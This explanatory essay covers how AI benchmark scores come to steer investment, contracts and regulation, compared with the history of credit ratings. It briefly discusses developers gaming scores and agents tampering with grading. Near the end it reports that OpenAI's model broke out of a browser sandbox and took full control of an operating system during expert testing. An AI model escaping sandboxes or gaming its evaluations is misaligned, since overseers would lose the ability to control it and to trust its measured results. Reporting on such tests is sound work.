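# What happens to AI capability benchmarks when markets and regulators rely on them

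## What is a capability benchmark, and when does it become infrastructure?

A capability benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to measure and compare what AI models can do. Each model receives a score, usually a percentage. A leaderboard is a public ranking of models by their scores.

Benchmarks have influenced the direction of AI research for decades. The journalist John Pavlus recounts in Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) that a 1987 speech recognition benchmark from DARPA, the US military's research agency, showed that the most advanced AI of the day could not beat simple statistical methods. The disappointment helped to make funding scarce for years. Interest returned in 2012, when a neural network beat its rivals on ImageNet, an image classification benchmark. Benchmark scores now also reach investors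 and corporate buyers, and appear in contracts and some laws.

### From a task to a headline

Terminal-Bench is a typical current benchmark. It tests AI agents, which are models that can act on a computer over many steps, in a terminal, the text window where programmers type commands. The simplest task, in *Terminal-Bench Task Design*, is to create a file and write "Hello, world!" in it. Most of the current tasks are far harder. *Terminal-Bench 3.0* (Shaw, 2026) lists tasks such as "medical-claims-processing", "heat-pump-warranty" and "memcached-backdoor". Agents may have to produce a database, a mathematical proof, an engineering design or a musical score.

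Each task has a written instruction, a sealed-off computing environment with the necessary files, and a set of tests for the finished work. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, a task counts as solved only if every test passes, so an agent that passes nine out of ten gets no credit. The tests run in a separate environment, which makes it harder for an agent to tamper with its grading. The final score is the percentage of tasks solved, and evaluators generally average it over several attempts, as the research group Epoch AI explains. Version 4.0, from August 2026, has 66 tasks, and the Terminal-Bench team allows up to eight hours for each.

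Stanford University researchers, the Laude Institute and a community of volunteers developed the benchmark. Anyone can download and run the tasks, so there are several evaluators (people or organisations that run a test and report the result).

When OpenAI launched its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, put Terminal-Bench 4.0 at the top of the coding table. Astra scored 57.9%, compared with 37.3% for OpenAI's previous model and 55.8% for Claude Fable 5.1, from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. The table had no margins of error. The Next Web (2026), a technology news site, included Terminal-Bench among the launch figures it repeated, crediting them to OpenAI.

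On the leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0*, the two-point lead shrinks to 0.3 points. Astra has 58.2% (±2.8 points) and Fable 5.1 has 57.9% (±3.8). With five attempts at each of 66 tasks, that gap amounts to one attempt in 330. The difference between the two models was too small for the test to resolve. OpenAI's figures were close to the leaderboard's, so there is no sign here of an inflated result.

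Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, reruns the same 66 tasks with the same agent software for every model. By late November 2026, its *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* ranked Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, first with 67.2%, two points ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Terminal-Bench 4.0 counts for 10% of the company's Intelligence Index, a weighted average of nine benchmarks. A reader who sees only the index can't tell how a model did on an individual task such as the heat pump warranty.

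### Whether the number means what its readers think

The basic question about any score is how well it supports the conclusions its users draw from it. This is called validity, and it depends on the user as well as the test. A Terminal-Bench score of 58% is decent evidence that an agent can finish many difficult, self-contained computer tasks with clear pass conditions. It is much weaker evidence that the agent can take over an insurer's claims department, where nobody has written the tests in advance and a nearly correct answer may have some value or do real harm.

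Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes test questions or answers. A contaminated model may reproduce a memorized solution that it could not have worked out. Benchmark makers have a few partial defences. The Terminal-Bench team dropped two tasks from version 4.0 because solutions had become public. It also marks its data with a canary string, a distinctive piece of text carrying a request that AI developers leave the material out of training, which works only if developers cooperate. A stronger defence is a private test set, made up of questions withheld from the public. Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 expert-written academic questions, has one, and Scale Labs says it is used to check periodically whether models have overfitted to the public questions.

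OpenAI ran into the problem with ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100%. People have often written about such flaws, and because of concerns that past exposure had affected the results, OpenAI built a second version from flaws of the previous three months. Astra scored 39.0% on the new version, still ahead of the previous model, which fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. Some of the drop in scores may come from harder problems in the new set, so it can't be used to measure contamination.

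Score inflation is a rise in scores without a matching rise in the quality they are meant to measure. Its causes include contamination, training narrowly for the test, and picking the best of several results.

A benchmark can also stop being useful because the models really do get better. It is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. *Terminal-Bench* (Merrill, Shaw, Carlini and colleagues, 2026) presented version 2.0 of the benchmark, on which no model reached 65%. By June 2026, the top two entries on the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard had scored 83.4% and 83.1%, each with a margin of error of about two points. The harder version 3.0 separated the models again. By the Terminal-Bench team's figures, two Anthropic models that had been 4.9 points apart on the old version were 12.7 points apart on the new one. The team now also removes individual tasks once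 every model in the latest generation solves them five times out of five.

The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and a consortium of contributors created Humanity's Last Exam for the same reason. Their paper, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), notes that models had passed 90% on an older and very popular knowledge test. Models are now approaching that level on the new exam too. The product page for Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the model's prices and, below them, its score of 74.2% on the exam.

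Goodhart's law describes what happens to a measure when people start to act on it. Charles Goodhart, an economist who advised the Bank of England, stated it in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy. Officials had found a stable statistical relationship between the amount of money in the economy and interest rates, but it broke down when they tried to use it to control the money supply. In its original form, the law holds that any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once someone puts pressure on it for control purposes. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law its popular wording in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

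The American social psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar conclusion in the 1970s from evaluations of social programmes. Campbell's law holds that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the activity it was meant to monitor. The claim about distortion goes further than Goodhart's law. For example, a school that drills its pupils for a test gets a misleading score and may also teach them less.

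### A test for infrastructure

Both laws turn on use. A score that nobody acts on creates little pressure, so it helps to have a working test of when a score has come to carry real weight. A score is infrastructure when it meets three conditions:

1. Other people's decisions depend on it.
2. Those people use it without checking it.
3. Replacing it would be costly.

Terminal-Bench meets the first condition at least in part, since AI companies use it to sell models and Artificial Analysis builds an index on it. The second condition holds only for some users. Most customers will never run the tasks, but Artificial Analysis does, and anyone with a few thousand dollars could. A full run of GPT-6 Astra cost about $3,300 on Snorkel AI's leaderboard. The third condition mostly fails, because the team went through five versions between May 2025 and August 2026, and the main burden of each change was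 running the models again.

A benchmark's version matters more when a contract or statute names the benchmark. Shaw recommends that developers cite the exact version with any score. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 83.1% on version 2.1 of Terminal-Bench, 33.8% on version 3.0 and 44.5% on version 4.0. It would meet a clause that demanded "60% on Terminal-Bench" under version 2.1 but not under the other two. Updating the benchmark is part of its makers' job, and the parties would have to renegotiate each time they did it.

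A threshold can make a small difference in a benchmark score worth a lot of money. Suppose a model's score on a 66-task benchmark rises from 59% to 61%. That is between one and two extra tasks, and with a margin of error of nearly three points, it may be luck. A researcher would make little of it. But if a customer has promised the developer $1 million for reaching 60%, the same increase earns that money, and the developer has a good reason to run the test again after a near miss. If a single run has a one-in-three chance of reaching 60%, the best of three independent runs has a chance of 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70%, even though the model has not improved.

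A developer may also want a lower score. If a law required costly safety audits for every model scoring 60% or above, the developer would prefer 59%. Contracts, laws and investment mandates whose effect depends on a score or rating are score-contingent rules.

### What a credit rating is

Credit ratings met all three conditions decades ago, and their history is the closest thing to a long record of what happens afterward. A company or government that wants to borrow can issue a bond, a promise to repay a sum with interest. Buyers want to know how likely they are to get their money back, but few have the time or skill to investigate every borrower. A credit rating agency investigates for them and publishes its opinion as a letter grade. Three agencies, Standard & Poor's, Moody's and Fitch, have about 95% of the business.

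Standard & Poor's and Fitch use grades that run from AAA, the safest, through AA, A, BBB, BB, B, CCC, CC and C to D, for a borrower that has defaulted. Plus and minus signs divide most of the grades, and each step, such as from BBB to BBB minus, is called a notch. Moody's uses nearly the same scale with different labels (Aaa, Baa and so on). Bonds rated BBB minus or better are investment grade, and anything lower is speculative, or "junk".

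A benchmark score reports how a model did on tasks it has already attempted, while a credit rating is a forecast that can be checked against later defaults. Standard & Poor's figures for companies from 1981 to 2008 look reassuring. On average, no AAA borrowers defaulted within a year, compared with 0.28% at BBB, 7.28% at B and more than 22% in the lowest group. The difference in default rates can be small even across the line between investment grade and junk. BBB minus, the lowest investment grade, had an average yearly default rate of 0.28%, and BB plus, the highest junk grade, had 0.68%. Many investors may hold the first but must avoid the second, so a borrower downgraded by that one notch can lose a large share of its potential lenders. As with the two-point gain, a small difference can have large consequences, but here far more money is at stake.

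Until the early 1970s, investors paid for the bond ratings they used. The large agencies then switched to an issuer-pays model, in which the borrower pays for the rating of its own bond, while a few small agencies kept charging investors. The large agencies defend the switch on the grounds that a rating is only a few letters long, so once one subscriber has it, everyone can get it for free. The worry is that borrowers will choose whichever agency rates them most favourably.

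Ratings later spread from single borrowers to more complicated products, especially bonds backed by mortgages. A bank pools thousands of home loans and sells investors rights to the homeowners' payments. It divides these rights into slices, called tranches, which take losses in a fixed order.

A $100 million mortgage pool might have a junior tranche of $5 million, a middle tranche of $15 million and a senior tranche of $80 million. If defaults cost the pool $8 million, the junior investors lose everything, the middle investors lose $3 million and the senior investors lose nothing. The senior tranche loses money only if losses exceed $20 million, which would take defaults on more than 40% of the pool if the bank recovers half the value of each failed loan. By this reasoning, an agency can rate the senior tranche AAA even though none of the homeowners would merit that rating.

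The rating then depends on how likely the agency thinks it is that many homeowners will default together. A figure of 40% is extremely unlikely if their troubles are unrelated, but much more likely if house prices fall across the whole country at once. The seller, who pays for the rating, wants the AAA slice to be as large as the agency will allow. Many of these ratings failed badly in the crisis that began in 2007.

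AI benchmarks are newer than credit ratings and easier to replace and check, but investors, buyers and lawmakers have started to rely on them too. Does the history of credit ratings and other high-stakes scores suggest that benchmarks will also lose their validity, that developers will game them, and that evaluators will come to depend on the companies they evaluate?

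## Where do investors, buyers and contracts rely on benchmark scores?

The strictest private use of a credit rating is in an investment mandate, the written rules that a fund manager has to follow. If a pension fund's mandate allows only AAA bonds, the manager can choose among them but can't buy an AA bond, even if they think the agency rated it too low. They may also have to sell a bond that loses its AAA rating.

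Most private uses of AI benchmark scores don't make an outcome depend on the score alone. Companies use some scores only to advertise a model, and people treat others as one of several factors in a decision. In a few contracts, who gets paid depends on the score.

### Advertising

By early 2026, scores on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified regularly appeared in launch posts, sales presentations, executive briefings and companies' plans for adopting AI, according to Ganhotra (2026) in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, an opinion article accepted by the magazine Communications of the ACM. The benchmark gives a model a real bug report or change request from an open-source software project and grades the model's fix with the project's own tests. OpenAI introduced it in August 2024 as a cleaned-up subset of an older benchmark.

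Developers also advertise scores that nobody outside the company can check. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it reported 73.1% on a test called "Expert-SWE (Internal)", up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4. Ganhotra points out that the announcement gave no results for competitors' models and no information about what was in the test. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, led with its own CursorBench in a launch the following month. Scores like these give a buyer little more than the developer's word that the new model is better than the old one.

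Ganhotra illustrates how buyers respond to advertised scores with an imaginary engineering director, who sees "70% on SWE-bench Verified" in a vendor's slides and reorganises a team around the model. The article's evidence about real buyers is a survey of 100 corporate chief information officers, who had come to use outside benchmark scores routinely when choosing a model. The scores therefore contributed to their decisions, but we can't tell from this how much, or how many of those companies would have bought something else without them.

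### Investors

Share prices can move on news about what a model can do, including its benchmark scores. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model with reported scores close to those of OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and coding. A week later Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lost nearly $600 billion in market value in a day.

Benchmark scores were only part of the reason investors sold. DeepSeek had put the cost of the final training run for R1's underlying model at less than $6 million, and investors worried that AI companies would need fewer chips than expected. The scores mattered because hardly anyone would have worried about a cheap model that scored poorly. But no rule forced anyone to sell. Shareholders who distrusted the scores, or who expected cheaper AI to increase demand for chips, could keep their shares. By contrast, a fund required to hold only AAA-rated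 bonds may have to sell a bond when a rating agency downgrades it.

US law makes a company liable to investors for material misstatements in its share prospectus, so the company has more legal reason to be careful about a benchmark score there than in a launch post. Investors still have to judge whether a few extra points on a coding test will increase revenue.

Economists have begun to study the connection between benchmarks and funding, as in *Benchmark Mineability and the Financing of AI Innovation* (Chan, 2026), a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research.

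### Buyers

The most detailed evidence about the people who choose and deploy models comes from interviews. For *More than Marketing?* (2024), Hardy, Reuel and colleagues interviewed 19 people in the United States in September 2024. Eight worked in research, eight in product roles and three in policy. The product group included a nurse, a chief technology officer and a venture capitalist as well as engineers.

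Research, product and policy staff all used benchmarks to compare models, but they disagreed about what a better score justified. In research, a better score could be enough on its own, and one team lead said that a paper that doesn't beat the benchmark won't get published. Product and policy staff wanted more evidence before they released a model to real users.

Low scores had more effect than high ones. After a drop, engineers could end up looking for a mistake just before a release or undoing a change that had seemed promising. One research engineer called a very bad result a "hammer blow" because it could end a project. A good result rarely secured one, since the model stayed under consideration but still faced other tests.

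The interviewees disagreed about how far even this went. A software developer told Hardy and colleagues, "I've never seen someone launch or not launch" on the basis of a benchmark, which would mean that low scores don't stop launches either. But a research scientist in a product role had heard people argue that a model was ready to launch because of its score, and this made the scientist nervous.

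One reason they discounted the scores was that a ranking doesn't show whether the best model is good enough. An AI engineer gave the example of a legal benchmark on which every model gets between 70% and 80%. A law firm can't tell from those scores whether to start using the models or wait for 95% or 99%, because that depends on what a mistake costs the firm and who would catch it. A senior engineer compared scores to body weight, which is useful for following one person from week to week but a poor way of comparing the health of two people.

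The other main complaint was that the tests had too little to do with the job. A doctoral student working on medical AI had found that results on multiple-choice questions did not carry over well to the clinic. Hardy and colleagues also cite a 2021 study of five AI tools in a US hospital, none of which met the expectations set by their accuracy against experts' answers. This is stronger evidence than an interviewee's opinion, though it concerns older and more specialised tools than today's general models.

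Interviewees who worked on speech recognition were much happier with their benchmarks than the others were. The usual measure in that field is the word error rate, the proportion of words a system gets wrong, and transcription customers mostly want the words to be right. One interviewee still wanted speakers of each language to spend a couple of hours trying to break the model.

Many of the others built their own tests. Some companies needed a test for their own safety policy, which no public benchmark could cover. The chief technology officer's company used no automated tests and checked results by hand, because the improvements it cared about were too subtle to score. Hand-checking is expensive, which several interviewees gave as the reason they didn't do more of it. The checkers were often the model's developers.

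Nineteen interviews can show how people reason about scores, but not how common each view is. Hardy and colleagues found participants through professional contacts, referrals and social media posts, and nearly all were men. People who volunteer to talk about benchmarks may know more about the benchmarks' faults than the average buyer. The interviews took place only a month after SWE-bench Verified came out, so they don't show how buyers responded to its later popularity.

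Buyers can also rely on benchmark scores more than their own accounts suggest. Suppose a company considers 20 models, takes the top three from a leaderboard and tests those on its own work. Its managers can honestly say that they chose on the basis of their own tests. But they had already used the leaderboard to eliminate 17 models, and the developer in fourth place lost the sale because of its score. This fits the interviews, where low scores affected decisions more than high ones. An AAA-only mandate similarly restricts what a fund manager can choose from, but the company can add the fourth model to its list whenever it likes.

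### Contracts

Hardy and colleagues trace benchmarks back to computer hardware tests that helped customers choose among a growing number of machines. Standardised tests were especially important to public bodies, which had to compare suppliers fairly and thoroughly. Private companies could use cheaper, less rigorous comparisons.

Software contracts often contain an acceptance test, which the supplier's system has to pass before the customer pays in full. A customer buying an AI system can set a minimum accuracy as the test. The supplier's full payment then depends on the score, so the supplier profits from a high one, much as a borrower profits from its own AAA rating. But the parties can write the test around the customer's own cases, which avoids the main complaints about public benchmarks and means that the score affects only that sale.

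Some industries may have a customary threshold that isn't written into contracts. Fintech Brainfood's newsletter article *The Benchmark Will Eat Finance* reports a claim by the company CoveLabs that the industry standard in fraud prevention is for an automated system to get more than 90% of its risk ratings right before a firm uses it. CoveLabs has its own benchmark to promote, FinCrimeBench, so its claim is weak evidence that firms apply such a standard.

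FinCrimeBench shows how difficult it would be to enforce a pass mark in a contract. It has 110 scenarios written by experts, and on a test of that size, a system that is right 90% of the time in the long run could easily score anywhere between 84% and 96%. If the pass mark were 90%, many results would therefore depend on chance, unless the parties used a much longer test or agreed in advance what to do about near misses.

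Another problem with naming a public benchmark in a contract is that the benchmark's makers or sponsors may abandon it. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that SWE-bench Verified no longer measured the abilities of the strongest coding models, and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. In July it withdrew that recommendation because an audit had found that about 30% of the public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro were broken. Customers who had written SWE-bench Verified into a contract in January, and switched to SWE-Bench Pro on OpenAI's advice, would have needed another replacement in July.

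An insurance payout can depend partly on an AI system's measured accuracy. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla began to offer cover for losses from underperforming AI systems through Lloyd's of London, the insurance market. Armilla assesses the system before the policy starts, and the policy can pay if the system later does worse than the assessment led the customer to expect. The company's example was a chatbot that had given correct information 95% of the time and later did so only 85% of the time. The customer also needs to have suffered a loss that the policy covers.

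Insurers have a stronger incentive to judge accurately than credit rating agencies do. An insurer that overestimates a system's accuracy at the start has to pay when the system falls short. A rating agency that grades a bond too highly may damage its reputation, but the investors take the loss.

Prediction markets tie money to scores most directly. On Polymarket and Kalshi, people can bet on which company will have the best AI model on a certain date. In 2025 both sites settled such bets using the leaderboard then known as LMArena, which ranks models by asking people to vote between two anonymous answers. If the top-ranked model wins the bet, a lead of one point pays as much as a lead of 50. LMArena measures popularity and has no fixed set of tasks, so it isn't a capability benchmark in the strict sense, but bets settled on one would work the same way.

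Gamblers collect the winnings from these bets, and the developer of the top model gets only publicity from the market. The bets therefore only weakly resemble a mandate, which controls whether the borrower can raise money. But they give a new group of people a financial interest in the ranking. An employee who knows that a strong model is about to come out could profit by betting on it, and so could anyone who found a way to influence the votes.

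### A contract about capability without a benchmark

Microsoft and OpenAI had far more at stake in measuring AI progress than any bettor, but they didn't use a benchmark. Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019 and acquired rights to its technology, excluding artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and its board was to decide when the company had reached it.

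OpenAI could therefore free itself from its obligations by declaring AGI early, while Microsoft would keep its access for longer if the declaration came late. In December 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported that the two companies had agreed the year before that OpenAI would have AGI once it had developed systems capable of generating about $100 billion in profit.

Profit has some advantages over a benchmark score in a contract. Accountants already know how to measure it, and a model can't raise it by memorising test answers. But profit measures business success, not capability. A very capable model might lose money because competitors had similar ones, and a much less capable model might make large profits from advertising. The reported wording also referred to profits that the systems could generate, so before those profits were earned, the parties could easily have disagreed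 about whether the systems were able to generate them.

The companies tried another method in October 2025. OpenAI could still declare that it had reached AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the claim. Until then, OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue. Unlike a fixed set of questions, a panel can consider new kinds of evidence, but neither side can predict its decision.

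In April 2026 the companies removed the condition, which had depended first on a board's judgment, then on a profit figure, and then on an expert panel. Under the revised agreement, OpenAI's revenue-share payments run until 2030 regardless of its technical progress, with a cap on the total. These terms do not require anyone to measure intelligence.

### How close these uses come to an AAA-only mandate

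A AAA-only mandate is powerful because the outcome is automatic, the borrower has a great deal to gain from the rating, and many funds have similar rules and use the same few agencies. The table ranks the private uses of AI scores by how closely they resemble such a mandate, closest first. It leaves out the Microsoft and OpenAI agreement because that agreement never depended on a score.

| Use | Role of the score | Main difference from an AAA-only mandate |
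|---|---|---|
| Purchase contract with a pass mark | Decides | The test may apply to only one sale |
| Bet on a leaderboard | Decides | The payout goes to gamblers instead of the developer |
| Insurance against a fall in accuracy | Contributes | The policy also requires a loss, and the insurer pays for an inflated score |
| Buyer's shortlist or customary threshold | Contributes, mainly by excluding models | The buyer can make exceptions and run its own tests |
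| Investment in AI companies | Contributes | Investors can ignore the score |
| Launch post or sales presentation | Advertises | Nobody has to act on it |

The uses are ranked by form, and ranking them by the amount of money involved could change the order. Shortlists come fourth, but they may affect developers more than all the bets and insurance policies combined if most corporate buyers start from the same few leaderboards. A developer that slipped down those leaderboards could lose many of its customers at once, even if no individual buyer had a binding rule.

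## What weight do laws and regulators give to benchmark scores?

Developers can't ignore a law that refers to a benchmark score, whereas companies buying a model can ignore a leaderboard they distrust. How much the score matters depends on its role in the law.

Suppose a model scores 60% on a test of hacking ability. A regulator may weigh the score alongside other evidence about the model. The score may create a rebuttable presumption, so that the regulator treats the model as dangerous unless the developer proves otherwise. It may cross a threshold that triggers duties, such as a yearly safety audit, whatever the developer argues. Or it may decide whether the developer gets the licence it needs to sell the model.

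Most AI laws use benchmark scores only as evidence. When lawmakers set a numerical trigger, they usually base it on the computing power used to train the model. The clearest exception is a Chinese national standard with a 90% pass mark.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU market. They must test these models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The European Commission can fine developers that don't comply up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

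A model belongs to this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* requires the assessment to use "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks", but it names no benchmark and sets no score. The only number in the article is a threshold for training compute, above which a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities. The threshold is 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

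Compute has a practical advantage over a benchmark score, because a developer can estimate it while planning the training run, before there is a model to test. A common method is to multiply the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data, and then by six. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would need about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, just over the threshold.

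The developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the compute threshold, or of learning that it will. It can then try to rebut the presumption by arguing that its model isn't among the most advanced despite the compute. The Commission expects to see the model's actual or forecast benchmark scores as part of this argument, so a developer making it wants those scores to look low. The developer has to prove its case, and promising strong safeguards won't help, because the question is what the model can do.

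The European Commission can also classify a model as posing systemic risk when its training compute is below the threshold. Annex XIII of the EU AI Act lists seven criteria for it to consider: the model's size, its training data, its compute, the kinds of input and output it handles, its results on benchmarks and other evaluations, its reach among businesses, and its number of registered users. The Act assigns no weights to these criteria, so a high benchmark score is one piece of evidence among several. Business user numbers have a stronger role than scores, because the Act presumes that a model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU has a high impact on the market.

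The Commission could give benchmarks a stronger role without a new statute, because it can change the thresholds and add benchmarks through delegated acts. The European Parliament and the member states' governments can block these acts but not rewrite them. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111*, the thresholds and benchmarks should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and risks.

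One study in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, proposes a way to base a regulatory threshold on benchmark scores. The method starts with many models' scores on a varied set of existing benchmarks. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, so a statistical technique called principal components analysis can compress the scores into one or a few numbers that keep most of the differences between models. A regulator could then set a cutoff on the resulting scale. If the Commission adopted this method, the people who wrote the benchmark questions would help determine which developers had extra legal duties.

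The Commission has been slow to change even the compute threshold. In February 2026, an internal note made a review of the threshold a priority for the year but postponed work on the criteria for systemic risk (LexisNexis, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*, 2026). By April, experts and EU governments had called for an update because tens of models were about to pass the threshold, which dated from 2023, but the Commission had not committed to one (Bertuzzi, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026). The threshold was still 10²⁵ in the July 2026 text of the Act. A benchmark score would probably go out of date faster. Terminal-Bench has had five versions, and a regulator working at the Commission's pace would have missed most of them.

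### Testing under the Code of Practice

The Act requires developers of models in the systemic-risk class to evaluate them under standardised protocols (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026, *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*). The Code of Practice, a voluntary document from 2025, sets out the details, and developers can follow it to show that they comply. Signatories define risk levels by what a model can do, decide which levels they will accept, and test the model to find out which level it has reached. They can use benchmarks, simulated tasks, attacks by expert testers and studies of how much a model helps people. The Code has no general pass mark, so the results serve as evidence, and the developer decides much of what that evidence has to show.

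Scores have a more direct effect on whether a signatory needs outside evaluators. The Code normally requires them, except for a model that is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process. To qualify for the exception, the new model must, among other conditions, score no higher than the old one on the relevant benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error. If the old model scored 40% on a biology benchmark and the new one scores 48%, the developer will usually have to find an outside evaluator. At 41%, it could argue that the difference is negligible.

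The European Commission's AI Office has held a workshop on who should count as a qualified and independent evaluator, and the Commission published the report as *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Since August 2026 the Office has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that this access isn't enough, because developers still decide what "safe" means, which test is conclusive and when to stop testing, and they don't have to disclose these as decisions. A regulator may therefore receive an accurate score without learning why the developer chose that test over a harder one.

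The Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, are the closest it comes to requiring a licence to sell. The rules do not yet apply. When they do, these systems will need a conformity assessment before they go on sale, though in many cases the maker can carry it out itself. The maker will also have to declare how accurate the system is. The rules require an "appropriate" level of accuracy but do not give a percentage.

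### China's 90% pass mark

China's national standard for generative AI services, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), took effect in November 2025. It requires at least 90% of a model's sampled output to be free of 31 types of risk. The list begins with inciting people to subvert state power and also includes discrimination, commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and invasions of privacy. For services in sensitive fields such as medicine, inaccurate and unhelpful answers also count.

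The standard requires the assessor to keep a bank of at least 2,000 questions, with at least 50 for each political or discriminatory risk and at least 20 for each of the others. The assessor has to update the bank every month. People check the model's answers to at least 1,000 randomly chosen questions, and software checks the answers to at least 1,000 using keywords or another AI model. At least 90% of the answers must pass each check.

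A chatbot could do well on this test by refusing every question. To prevent that, the assessor also asks at least 300 questions that the chatbot should refuse and 300 that it should answer. The chatbot has to refuse at least 95% of the first group and no more than 5% of the second. The questions it should answer include some on China's political system, history and national heroes, so a developer can't pass by making its chatbot avoid those subjects.

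With 1,000 questions, luck matters much less than it would on FinCrimeBench's 110 scenarios. A model that gives acceptable answers 92% of the time in the long run would pass either check about 99 times in 100, while a model at 88% would pass about three times in 100.

The "GB/T" in the standard's number, GB/T 45654-2025, means that it is recommended, so missing the 90% mark isn't in itself an offence. But the mark can affect whether a company may offer a chatbot to the Chinese public. In practice, the company must first complete a filing and registration process for AI services that can influence public opinion, and officials use the standard in that process. The 90% figure is among the main requirements, while the refusal rates and the size of the question bank are in an appendix "for reference". Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which published an English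 translation, considers it unclear how far China can enforce the stricter measures while its AI companies are competing so fiercely.

This is probably the nearest thing to a statutory pass mark for AI models, but it differs from a credit rating in several ways. It measures how often a model produces forbidden or harmful content, so a very capable model could fail it. There is no single official set of questions. A company assessing its own service can write a question bank that meets the specification, so two companies could both report 93% on different questions. State bodies issued the standard, but Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek helped draft it, which gave companies a say in the test they would have to pass.

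### The United States

No US federal law makes a developer's duties depend on a benchmark score. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report safety test results, but it used training compute to determine which models were covered. The threshold was 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU figure. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The main federal body for AI testing is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical guidance but cannot stop a model's release. In 2025 its Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested models from China's DeepSeek on 19 benchmarks and concluded that they trailed the best American models, but the comparison had no legal effect. In January 2026 NIST published draft guidance on automated benchmark tests of language models, covering how to choose a test for a given purpose, run it and report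 the results. The guidance is voluntary, though a contract or a later law could make it compulsory.

States have gone further. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with yearly revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework, including the thresholds they use to decide whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe. Before releasing a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and explain how far outside evaluators were involved. The state can fine developers up to $1 million for breaking their own frameworks, but it doesn't choose the tests or set a pass mark.

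New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, similarly requires a written safety plan and sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting serious incidents. In both states, the size of the developer and its models determines who has duties. Test results serve as evidence, and developers largely produce that evidence about themselves.

Members of Congress had made three stronger proposals by December 2026, none of which had become law. The AI policy newsletter Transformer compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

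Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, so evaluations would mainly give the regulator evidence for deciding whether to block a model. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer released an advanced model, and the weight of any score would depend on how the regulator made its decisions. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Officials would need some way to measure capability to enforce such a limit, so this proposal may have the most use for a benchmark.

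### Developers' own thresholds

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each tied their decisions about releasing models to capability thresholds of their own. OpenAI's are in its Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023. A model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions, neither of which includes a score. The first is that it can find unknown flaws of every severity level in many well-defended real systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. The second is that it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal.

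OpenAI first acted on this threshold while still unsure whether a model had crossed it. In August 2026, it announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, which it later released as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) attributes this conclusion to internal evaluations and expert assessments. The company paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all of the model's agentic work for risky actions.

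OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. The evidence included benchmarks such as ExploitBench, despite the concerns about contamination. OpenAI also had experts test the model against a hardened browser and operating system. Astra found unknown flaws in both, broke out of the browser's sandbox, and went from an ordinary user's access to full control of the operating system. OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release, limited access to its most advanced hacking abilities, and then judged its own safeguards good enough for a launch. The scores therefore helped show that the model had reached a threshold that triggered duties, but OpenAI set the threshold, interpreted the evidence and decided when it had fulfilled the duties.

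An outside test later supported the rating. The UK government's AI Security Institute and the security firm SpecterOps built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. According to the institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the aim was to test whether a model could find a way in when nobody had deliberately planted one. The institute's earlier simulations had included a weak path for models to find.

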